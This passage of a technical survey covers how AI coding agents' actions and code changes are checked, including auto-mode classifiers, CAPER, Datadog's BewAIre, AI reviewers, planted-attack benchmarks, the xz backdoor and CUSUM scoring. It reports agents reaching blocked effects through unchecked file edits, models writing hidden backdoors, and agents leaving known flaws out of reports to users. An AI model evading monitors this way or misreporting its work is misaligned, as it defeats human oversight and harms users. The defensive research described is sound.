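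Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, measured how many actions never reach auto mode's classifier. They gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, many deliberately vague, such as a request to cancel stale jobs on a shared computing cluster. For each request, they specified which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items, which had the same effect without a check.

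Sending those edits to the classifier might not have helped much. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the test around permitted and forbidden targets that closely resembled each other. They also tested the version from April 2026, before the improvements that Anthropic announced in August. The files they used were live records, where an edit takes effect immediately, whereas a harmful line in source code does nothing until something runs it.

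That delay gives auto mode another chance to catch harmful code. The classifier receives the agent's earlier edits along with its other tool calls, and Anthropic instructs it to judge what a command will actually do. If the agent writes a harmful script and then tries to run it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It could likewise connect `npm test` with a harmful edit the agent made to auth.ts a minute earlier.

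It can't do this for code that the agent didn't write, because the harness removes the contents of any files the agent has read. In Willison's example, a third-party package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, since the command looks like ordinary setup.

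### Running a command to see what it does

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called CAPER to handle commands whose text doesn't reveal their effects. Their example is `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the program. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, so it can remove only the build files in one project but the source code and project history in another.

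Before running a command, CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's container and disconnects the network. It then records which files the command changes, whether the command reads any secrets and where it tries to connect. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the command's output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

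To test it, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites one of the project's files. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when CAPER ran as a Claude Code hook in place of the built-in classifier. CAPER also blocked fewer of the harmless versions, 2.0% compared with 3.9%.

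The comparison used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judging model for both systems and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so it is a fair test of what CAPER's evidence adds. But the 62.7% isn't a harm rate for auto mode as Anthropic runs it. The difference was much smaller on SABER, a benchmark with a wider variety of harms, where the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Making the approver more suspicious would not have worked as well as giving it a report of each command's effects. Without the report, CAPER's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With it, the approver blocked 1.0%, and fewer dangerous tasks ended in harm. Having the approver read the relevant files and predict the command's effects reduced harm just as much, but it was still unsure and again blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Running the command added about half a second to each approval.

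CAPER is good at catching harm that happens right away, such as a deleted file. A backdoor in auth.ts that accepts an expired login might do nothing unusual while the tests run, so the report would not show it. CAPER also checks only shell commands and leaves edits to the harness.

### Moving the check closer to the code

Auto mode now does more to check code than it did at first. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, as of a check on 12 November 2026. Edits inside the working directory still skip the classifier, except edits to a list of protected files and folders. Many of these, such as the files that run whenever someone opens a terminal, hold settings that other programs load automatically.

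More importantly, Anthropic's default rules now block the agent from committing or pushing a change that would send secrets outside the repository when the code runs, such as a GitHub Actions file that passes a password to a server that didn't already receive it. To override the block, the user has to say what the code will do, not just ask for a commit. Other rules forbid the agent from disabling a security test or redirecting a program to an outside server unrelated to the task.

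The APP_KEY line in auth.ts could fall under the rule about secrets. Because the classifier receives the user's messages, it could distinguish telemetry the user requested from a transfer nobody mentioned. The secrets rule would not apply to the reversed comparison that accepts expired logins, because that code sends nothing. Anthropic's published detection rates are for dangerous actions and don't measure how often the new rules catch a harmful line in a commit.

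A team that wants to check every edit can write its own hook. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that runs a quick static analysis tool for ordinary errors after each edit to a Python file. It adds any findings, such as an undefined name, to the result that the model receives. A security scanner could run at the same point, or before the harness writes the file. YUL works so well because a registry provides a definitive record of which release is newest. There is no such record of what a line of code is for, and a single edit may contain too little of the change for a scanner or a model to infer the code's purpose.

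## How well do automated reviewers inspect a finished change?

A hook usually receives one edit at a time, whereas a pull request reviewer has the whole change and often the rest of the project. A review can also take several minutes without delaying the agent, so it can include checks that are slower and use more computation. Reviewers range from simple ones that match code against fixed patterns to elaborate ones that send an agent to investigate where the change came from.

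### What a pattern rule can find

A static scanner such as Semgrep compares a project's code with a library of rules. A Semgrep rule looks much like the code it should find, with gaps where the details may vary. A rule for the line that sends APP_KEY to an outside server could be:

```
fetch($URL, {..., body: process.env.$NAME, ...})
```

Here `$URL` stands for any address, `$NAME` for any variable name, and the dots for any other settings. Semgrep parses both the rule and the project's code into trees, then reports every place where the code matches the rule. The rule would find the APP_KEY line wherever it appeared, but it can't distinguish legitimate telemetry from theft unless somebody adapts it to the project.

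Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested how many defects such rules find when nobody has adapted them. The study used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects, and 25 of them contained a total of 31 planted defects. Wynter scanned the changes with the default rules of nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube (another general scanner), and the usual checkers for each programming language. Together the tools caught 8 of the 31 defects and raised no alarms on the lines changed by the five correct pull requests.

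The Rust compiler and its companion checker, Clippy, caught six of the eight. For example, one project's settings ban a risky kind of Rust code, so the build rejected a change that used it. Most of the 23 missed defects broke rules that no tool contains by default. Some of these rules stop a project's data-handling code from importing its web code, and others require a test with every new command. Code that breaks such a rule may be normal in another project.

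CodeAssure, a commercial checker, fully caught 24 of the 31 planted defects and partly caught the other seven. Wynter, who works for the company that makes CodeAssure, had configured it with each project's rules, including the kinds of rules the defects broke. Wynter acknowledges that the comparison shows the value of knowing a project's rules, not that CodeAssure is a better scanner in general. Semgrep and SonarQube also accept custom rules, but somebody has to write them.

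An AI reviewer without the rules didn't help much either. GitHub's Copilot reviewed the same pull requests with its default settings, and a coding agent then tried to act on its comments. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent repaired the defects in 40% of runs, compared with 28% when it worked alone. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 46% and 47%. Neither difference was statistically significant. After reading Copilot's comments, the agent also edited the five correct pull requests in 12 of 15 runs with each model.

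None of Wynter's defects was an attack, but default rules can do just as badly with security flaws. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on pull requests with known vulnerabilities. Its security rules applied to 21 of 31 cases. It raised one serious alarm, about an unrelated issue, and detected none of the known vulnerabilities. Many of these were missing checks, which often give a rule no pattern to match.

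Even a scanner built to find malicious code has trouble judging whether code is meant to do harm. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a scan of 120,000 code repositories that flagged 1,553 as potentially malicious. Manual reviewers rejected 502, about a third, because they found no clear malicious intent. Most of these false alarms were borderline software or legitimate tools, such as remote-management programs, which run commands on someone's machine much as malware does.

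### How Datadog's reviewer judges a diff

Datadog built a reviewer called BewAIre to judge intent directly. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe its first version in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. For each pull request, the system extracts the diff and adds some context, such as the author and the type of repository. A language model then classifies the change as benign or malicious and explains why. If the change is classified as malicious, the system alerts Datadog's security engineers, who investigate it. BewAIre doesn't check for ordinary bugs or style problems, which are left to other reviewers.

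The model worked well on small diffs but was less accurate on large ones, such as upgrades that replace thousands of lines of third-party code. BewAIre therefore splits a large diff into chunks, between files where possible, otherwise between lines, and within a line only as a last resort. The model classifies each chunk, and the whole diff gets the worst verdict, so one malicious chunk is enough to classify the pull request as malicious.

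Flagging a whole diff if any of its chunks is flagged keeps a small piece of malicious code from being missed among thousands of harmless lines, but it also gives a large diff more chances to set off a false alarm. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, a harmless diff of seven chunks would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm. A chunk may also lack the code that would explain it, so the model can flag harmless code or miss malicious code.

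BewAIre's early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Over six months, Lamb and colleagues cut this to 0.03%. They added descriptions of recurring false alarms to the model's instructions, excluded some safe patterns, such as demonstration environments, and added hundreds of hand-labelled examples. They also ran the system for several months without it affecting anyone's work, while security staff marked each alert as right or wrong. In-house specialists in simulated attacks tried to fool it, including with prompt injections.

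Datadog built its own test set because no collection of malicious pull requests existed. The set contains real attacks, attacks that people or models wrote for the test, and harmless changes, some of which look risky. BewAIre was over 99.3% accurate on this set. It also caught every malicious commit linked to the known npm compromises in a separate Datadog collection.

BewAIre's accuracy is higher than its detection rate because most of the test cases were harmless and the system cleared nearly all of them. Lamb and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes cleared. This implies a detection rate of about 87%, so BewAIre would miss roughly one malicious change in eight.

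### Adding an investigator

The second version has two stages, which *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) calls the filter and the review. In the filter stage, an inexpensive model reads the diff and decides only whether anything looks suspicious. Only if the filter flags a change does a more capable model investigate it as an agent, with tools for reading other files, listing earlier commits and looking up the author's history. The agent can check whether a later commit quietly removed something suspicious and whether a new dependency's name imitates that of a well-known package. It can also look up dependencies in a public vulnerability database.

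In one hackerbot-claw pull request, for instance, the filter found a command hidden in a file's name, and the agent reported that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers. Account details like these are circumstantial evidence that a pattern rule or a diff can't provide. They don't prove intent, since honest contributors can also have new accounts, and they wouldn't help with an attack from a trusted colleague's stolen account.

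On 690 test diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% (about 18 errors) to 99.86% (one error) and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. The remaining error must be a missed attack, and the system probably missed one without the second stage too. The second stage therefore improved accuracy by flagging fewer harmless changes, not by catching more malicious ones.

That result follows from the design, because the agent never examines a change that the filter has passed. Doutre and colleagues had to compensate by making the filter flag changes more readily. They also found that it accepted web addresses that resembled Datadog's. They fixed this with an ordinary program that extracts every address from a diff, compares it with a list of likely imitations and gives the result to the model.

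Seventeen false alarms in 690 diffs is a rate of at least 2.5%, about 80 times the 0.03% given for the first version. Doutre and colleagues don't explain the gap. The two figures may come from different sets of changes, and a set with a lot of harmless but risky-looking code would produce more false alarms than ordinary work. The 0.03% rate can't come from a few hundred pull requests, since one false alarm in 690 would already be 0.14%.

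Datadog has a commercial interest in BewAIre's results because it sells malicious pull request detection to customers. Its staff also built the system, chose the test cases and labelled them. They kept adding new attacks and recent false alarms to the data they used to improve BewAIre. Neither account describes testing on cases the developers had never seen, so some of the improvement may come from tuning the system to the test cases.

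### Checking whole packages

A diff that adds a dependency may contain only the package's name, so Datadog extended BewAIre to inspect the packages themselves. Many are too large for the investigating agent to read at once. Doutre and colleagues got the best results by giving the agent a map of the package, with file names, sizes and the locations of functions, and letting it open the parts it wanted. With failed runs counted as errors, this approach identified 95.2% of malicious packages, compared with 94.1% when the agent got the whole package whenever it fitted and 94.9% when the package was split into chunks. The map's bigger advantages were that it eliminated failed runs and cost much less.

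The complete system detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. Doutre and colleagues call its false positive rate "low" but don't give a number. The omission matters because *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), which tested 13 models on 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages, found that they caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged harmless ones too. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The study recommends using models to choose packages for people to examine, which is how Datadog uses BewAIre on packages from public registries.

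Datadog estimates that checking a package of median size, about 5,000 tokens, costs $0.025 on average. The filter accounts for $0.016 of that. The agent costs $0.17 each time it runs, but the estimate assumes that only 5% of packages reach it, so it adds less than a cent on average. For a package at the 90th percentile of size, with 87,000 tokens, the estimate is $0.072. Datadog projected these costs from the sizes of the 10,000 most popular npm packages, and they would rise if the filter sent more than 5% of packages to the agent.

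A registry scan can also be quick. In May 2026, BewAIre detected a malicious update to the npm package node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog told its customers less than 50 minutes later. However, one case doesn't show how many other malicious packages the system missed.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer holds back

OpenAI's code reviewer looks for serious bugs of any kind, so its comments go to the developer who is trying to finish the change. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers explain that developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. They therefore chose precision over recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss more bugs. (An earlier OpenAI model for criticising code, CriticGPT from 2024, handled simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.)

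They express the choice as a formula for the expected value of a comment:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the effort of checking it and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. A comment is worth making if the result is above zero, that is, when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and the trust lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another ten minutes. The reviewer should comment if it is more than 21% sure.

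If a backdoor would take 100 hours to clean up and the other inputs stay the same, the same formula makes a warning worthwhile at a probability of just 0.25%. At that threshold, only one warning in 400 would be right. Few developers would keep reading them, and the loss of trust from each false alarm would soon be far greater than the ten minutes assumed. A reviewer tuned for developers looking for bugs is therefore badly tuned for finding rare attacks. Datadog avoids some of this conflict by sending BewAIre's alerts to security staff.

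OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. A change is only rough evidence that the comment was right, because authors often used Codex to respond, and Wynter's experiment showed that an agent readily edits correct code after reading a review.

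Trębacz and colleagues also measured how many known bugs the reviewer found when they limited the number of tokens it could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. But it found fewer bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell more steeply as the token limit decreased. This may be because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, although Codex's bugs may also be harder to find.

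The known bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed. The test therefore left out any bug the earlier reviewer had missed and contained no planted attacks. OpenAI's figures show that developers find many of the comments useful, but the figures don't include a detection rate for malicious code.

### How far beyond the diff to look

Most early AI reviewers read only the diff, which is fast. OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way and found that it caught many important problems but raised many false alarms. When GPT-5 could also read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

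Chen and colleagues used PRGuard, a reviewer they built, to measure what the extra evidence adds. PRGuard first collects code related to the change, such as functions that call it and similar functions elsewhere. It then proposes a possible vulnerability and checks each step of its reasoning against the code before it blocks the pull request. The researchers had recorded in advance which flaw each review should name and what evidence would establish it.

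They compared PRGuard with the same models reading only the diff on 19 pull requests:

| | GPT-5.5, diff only | GPT-5.5, PRGuard | DeepSeek v4-pro, diff only | DeepSeek v4-pro, PRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the change | 9 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Named the right flaw | 13 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Supported it with the right evidence | 6 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

The models could often guess the flaw from the diff, but they needed the surrounding code to prove it. PRGuard also adds separate reasoning steps and a store of known flaw types, so the wider evidence may not account for all of the improvement. The difference was clearest in 12 cases where the flaw was a missing check, which a reviewer may notice only by finding a similar function that has one. With only the diff, GPT-5.5 blocked one of the 12, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With PRGuard, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek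 blocked five.

A reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. In one pull request, a user could resume another project's saved work by supplying its identifier. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change because of how a secret appeared in the browser. Fixing that would have left the real flaw in place. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 pull requests but identified the right flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence was outside the changed files.

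PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 22 of the 31 vulnerable pull requests and identified 22 of the flaws, while CodeRabbit identified 16. PRGuard's entire lead comes from 12 cases it had helped to select by discovering the vulnerabilities while running on GPT-5.5. PRGuard with DeepSeek identified ten of those 12 flaws and CodeRabbit four. Each identified 12 of the other 19. PRGuard also blocked four or five of 50 harmless pull requests, depending on the model, while CodeRabbit blocked none of the six it received.

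A reviewer with access to the whole repository may still not look in the right place. Chen and colleagues let a Codex agent search freely through seven of the vulnerable projects, twice each. In four projects, the evidence was in the files that the pull request had changed, and Codex named three of the four flaws. In the other three, finding the flaw required comparing the change with a similar but unconnected part of the program. Codex blocked the change in four of those six runs but never named the flaw. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches CodeRabbit's.

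The paper calls all these pull requests malicious, but the 31 in the CodeRabbit comparison contained vulnerabilities from real projects, and nothing suggests their developers meant harm. The comparison therefore tests whether a reviewer can find a vulnerability, not whether it can recognise an attack.

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports what it costs Cloudflare, a network and security company, to let automated reviewers read beyond the change itself in daily use. Up to seven specialised agents examine a change for security, performance and other matters, and each can search the rest of the project. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings, checks doubtful ones against the code and decides whether to block the change. In 30 days, the system completed 131,246 reviews. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98, while the most expensive 1% cost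 more than $4.45 each.

Cloudflare's engineers overrode its automated review system on 288 of 48,095 proposed changes, or 0.6%. This doesn't measure the false positive rate, because the system approves most changes, and engineers can also handle a mistaken finding by replying to it or changing the code. Like Meta's RADAR, the system gives small changes a lighter review. This saves money, but a serious attack can fit into one or two lines. Cloudflare partly addresses this by fully reviewing any change to login or encryption files. It has not published a test of the system with planted attacks.

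### When somebody plants the flaw

Two studies from 2026 used attacks that AI agents had written on purpose. For *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), agents wrote 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, most of them web software in Python. Each attack came with a program that proved it worked. The researchers counted an attack as detected only if the reviewer identified what the planted code allowed an attacker to do. These are the detection rates when the whole attack was in one pull request:

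| Reviewer | Model | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Copilot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
| Copilot | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |

The rate varied by 11 percentage points between reviewers using the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the software around the model matters. Within Claude Code, changing the model changed the rate by 12 points. All of these models are small or have since been replaced by stronger ones, so current reviewers would probably do better. Wang and colleagues don't report how often these reviewers flagged harmless pull requests.

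Some reviewers recognized what the code did but missed its malicious purpose. One attack made two changes that weakened a website's "trust this browser" feature, so a thief could keep using a stolen login cookie after the owner changed the password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but took them for a deliberate tradeoff between security and convenience, and reported no security problem.

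*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger reviewers. The researchers gave six attacking models, running as agents, maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. The models produced 1,088 valid attacks, each with a hidden memory-safety flaw and an input that triggered it. Reviewing agents then examined the code without seeing that input and had to repair any flaw they found. The researchers ran the input again on the reviewed code and counted a review as successful only if the attack no longer worked, regardless of the reviewer's written report.

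Claude Code caught 85% of the attacks with Sonnet 5 and 88% with Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. These percentages include 427 attacks that the attacker spread over a longer project history. The other 661 were each in a single commit, and the table shows the share of those that still worked after review.

| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw added during an assigned task | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
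| Commit made to resemble a real fix | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |

The reviewers caught nearly everything in the first group. They had more trouble with the second, especially when the commit repaired only part of the original problem. A reviewer may confirm that the repair is sensible without noticing what it leaves out. When a project copies a fix from elsewhere, Yang and colleagues suggest checking that the copy includes every part of the original fix and its tests.

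These rates are much higher than those in *PRWeaver*, partly because the models are stronger and partly because a reviewer can confirm these flaws by experiment. A C program can be built to stop with an error when it touches memory it shouldn't. A web application that shows a customer the wrong record gives no such signal, because it can't detect that the record was private. The 85% to 91% rates therefore aren't representative of malicious code in general.

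Reviewers did better when they ran the code. Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks in commits made to resemble a fix when it only read the code, and 94% when it built or ran something. Part of that difference may arise because a reviewer that already suspects a flaw is more likely to test for it. Running the project's existing tests didn't help, and those tests usually passed even when the attack was present. Reviewers did better when they wrote their own test inputs.

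A second reviewer from another company would also have caught many of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. GPT-6-Sol stopped 69% of them. This supports Monperrus's proposal to use several independent reviewers, although each extra reviewer can add false alarms.

When the Claude models missed an attack, they usually approved the change. When GPT-6-Sol missed one, it usually rejected the change but repaired the wrong part of the code, much as CodeRabbit blocked changes for the wrong reason. GPT-6-Sol left the code untouched in only 21 of the 1,088 attacks, so a team that discarded every change it rejected, instead of accepting its repairs, would have stopped about 98% of them. That policy would be practical only if GPT-6-Sol rarely rejected honest work, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

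## Why is a long series of small changes harder to judge?

A reviewer of a single pull request can see everything needed to judge it in one place. But an agent that works for hours makes hundreds of edits and runs hundreds of commands, and a project accepts changes for years. A reviewer who checks each step separately can miss an attack whose evidence is spread over steps that each look ordinary. False positives also add up over many steps, even if the rate for one step seems negligible.

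Suppose one change to auth.ts lets a project set how long a login stays valid. Weeks later, another change tidies the settings files and removes that value, so logins never expire. A reviewer has good reason to approve each change, because the first adds a sensible option, the second removes a line that seems to do nothing, and only the two together create the flaw.

The more steps a session has, the more likely a check is to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for auto mode. At that rate, a session of 200 harmless steps has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Lowering that chance to 5% would require a false positive rate of 0.026% per step, about a sixteenth of the measured rate, and a check adjusted to flag so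 few harmless steps would usually miss more attacks.

In practice, errors are seldom independent. A check that wrongly flags a project's deployment script will do so every time the agent runs the script, so some sessions get many false alarms and others get none. Fewer than 55% of sessions would then have a false alarm, although the average would still be 0.8 per session.

An attack spread over several steps also gives the check several chances to catch it. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the check would catch the attack 41% of the time. But if each step looks as harmless as honest work, its chance of raising an alarm is only the false positive rate. If that rate is 0.4%, the check would catch the five-step attack 2% of the time.

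### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known attack of this kind took more than two years and was apparently the work of people. It targeted xz Utils, a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, comes with almost every Linux system. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained the project. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent it a small, harmless patch, and more useful patches followed. In the spring of 2022, Collin received complaints about slow progress, and pressure to bring in another maintainer, from several accounts with little other history. By early 2023, Jia Tan could add changes directly, and that March published a release.

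Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024. Most of it was inside files that looked like sample archives for testing, which a compression project would normally keep. The lines that unpacked it during a build were in the release archive but not in the public repository, so even someone who read every commit would not have seen them. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for remote logins.

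Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring performance on a test version of Debian Linux, Freund noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. Freund traced the delay to liblzma and reported the backdoor on an Openwall mailing list on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but generally not the stable versions that most servers use.

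The discovery supports checking what software does when it runs, as CAPER does with an agent's commands. But it depended on a side effect that happened to be noticeable and an engineer curious enough to pursue it. Nobody knows how many similar attacks remain undiscovered.

In hindsight, the project had plenty of warning signs. A newcomer gained control quickly, strangers applied pressure, and files appeared that nobody could read as text. Each had an innocent explanation, and many honest projects show one or two of the same signs. Checking for each sign separately means either ignoring it or raising false alarms on many of those projects.

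### Adding up weak evidence

A running suspicion score offers a way out. The usual method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each change gets a score, *s*, and the checker keeps a total, *S*, which starts at zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ)

The checker raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, *h*. The score *s*ₜ is the log-likelihood ratio for change *t*. To calculate it, the checker divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the change belongs to an attack by the probability of seeing it in honest work, then takes the natural logarithm. The score is positive when the evidence is more likely in an attack and negative when it is more likely in honest work.

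For example, suppose that 9% of changes in attacks alter login code without adding a test, compared with 4% of honest changes. The ratio is 2.25, and its logarithm is about 0.8. With a threshold of 3.5, five such changes in a row give these totals:

| Change | Score | Running total | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | No |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | No |
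| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | Yes |

No single change comes close to the threshold, but the fifth change takes the total past it. BewAIre's worst-verdict rule, by contrast, catches a single obviously suspicious chunk in a large diff but doesn't add up several doubtful ones.

As *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) explains for a problem in physics, an alarm at a threshold of *h* means that, for at least one possible starting point, the observations since then are at least e^*h* times likelier if something changed than if nothing did. For a threshold of 3.5, that is about 33 times. The odds of an attack are still much lower than 33 to 1, because attacks are rare.

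The "max(0, ...)" in the formula matters most against a patient attacker. Honest changes have negative scores on average, so a plain sum would keep falling during a long period of good work. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies the method to radio signals, points out that the sum would then need time to climb back to zero after a real change, which delays the alarm. In the example, a change without the warning sign scores about −0.05, so 300 of them would take a plain sum down to −15, and it would take 19 suspicious changes to get back above zero. CUSUM resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so a contributor such as Jia Tan can't build up credit with two years of useful patches.

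### What the sum takes for granted

The result depends on how accurate the scores are. *Score-Based Change-Point Detection and Region Localization for Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* (2026) notes that classic CUSUM requires the distribution of the evidence both before and after the change. A team can measure how often honest changes alter login code without an accompanying test. The corresponding figure for attacks is much harder to get, as Datadog found when it had to build its own test set. If the true figure for attacks were 5% instead of 9%, each change should score 0.22, and five would total only 1.1.

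A small bias can be as harmful as a large error. If honest changes scored +0.02 on average instead of slightly below zero, the total would reach 3.5 after about 175 changes without any attack. The radio study solved a similar problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, halfway between the averages expected before and after a change in the signal. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a similar method for chatbots, where an attacker may lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. It subtracts the average score of harmless conversations from each turn's score, so the total stays near zero until the scores are consistently higher than normal. An agent's work varies more than a radio signal, and the normal score for a deployment project will differ from that for a web page.

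Each edit's score must also add new evidence. If five edits look suspicious only because they all belong to one unfamiliar refactoring, the checker counts the same fact five times.

The checker must also decide which changes to judge together. If it puts all of a project's work into one series, honest changes dilute the suspicious ones. A dozen honest changes scattered among the five in the example would reduce the final total from 4.0 to 3.4, below the threshold. If it includes only unusual changes, unrelated quirks of different developers can add up to an alarm. It could link changes by author, by file, or by whether one change uses a value that another sets. The last method would connect the two harmless-looking edits to login expiry, but it requires analyzing the whole program. Trying every possible grouping would find more attacks but also produce more false alarms from coincidence.

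Even with perfect scores and links, the threshold trades speed of detection against robustness to false alarms, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes. With a threshold of *h*, the theory guarantees an average of at least e^*h* honest changes between false alarms. A threshold of 3.5 guarantees 33 changes, though the real interval can be much longer. A guarantee of 10,000 needs a threshold of about 9.2, and raising the alarm would then take 12 suspicious changes instead of five. CUSUM makes good use of weak evidence, but an attack of two or three changes may never produce enough to raise the alarm.

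### Flaws that spread without an attacker

A series of changes can also become dangerous without anyone intending it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tested whether agents copy flaws from surrounding code. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a developer had once made a memory-safety mistake, and removed the code there. They then asked agents to write it again in two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check.

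All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of attempts that compiled and withstood the original attack fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The task was identical in both versions, so the surrounding code must have caused the difference. The study used tasks selected for having a close parallel elsewhere in the project, so the average drop in everyday work is probably smaller.

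A second experiment used 96 tasks in which the agent built a new web service next to finished ones that it didn't need. Compared with having no neighbouring services, insecure neighbours reduced the share of new services that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Neighbours had little consistent effect when their flaws couldn't occur in the new service, so the agents were reusing particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless around bad code.

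Instructions to the agents changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or asking them for secure code, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points.

The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate conversation, they explained 76.5% of their choices by saying that they had followed similar code elsewhere. Yet the agents almost never mentioned the danger in their final reports to the user. Three of the five models never did, and the best did so in 11.8% of cases. Asking an agent to review its own work is therefore an easy extra check for accidental flaws, but the researchers asked only about vulnerable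 code, so their results don't show how often an agent would report nonexistent bugs in good code.

Copying also weakens reviewers such as PRGuard, which find missing checks by comparing similar functions. If an agent has already copied the flaw into all the similar functions, a new function with the same flaw looks normal. The researchers expect copied flaws to accumulate as each becomes a model for the next. That is plausible, and the effect grew with the number of neighbours in the web-service experiment, but the study tested only one step of copying.

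### Does repeated revision make code less secure?

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs that had no known vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, feeding every answer into the next request. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Programs had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

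Requests for new features produced 158 vulnerabilities in total, requests for speed produced 124, and requests for better security produced 38. In one series of requests for speed, the model removed a check on memory limits in the first round and had written its own unsafe memory management by the seventh. A reviewer who saw only the seventh version might not have known that the check had existed.

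*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 96 series of revisions, again with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the series had more vulnerabilities than at the start. The figure was 28.6% when the prompts asked the model to strengthen security.

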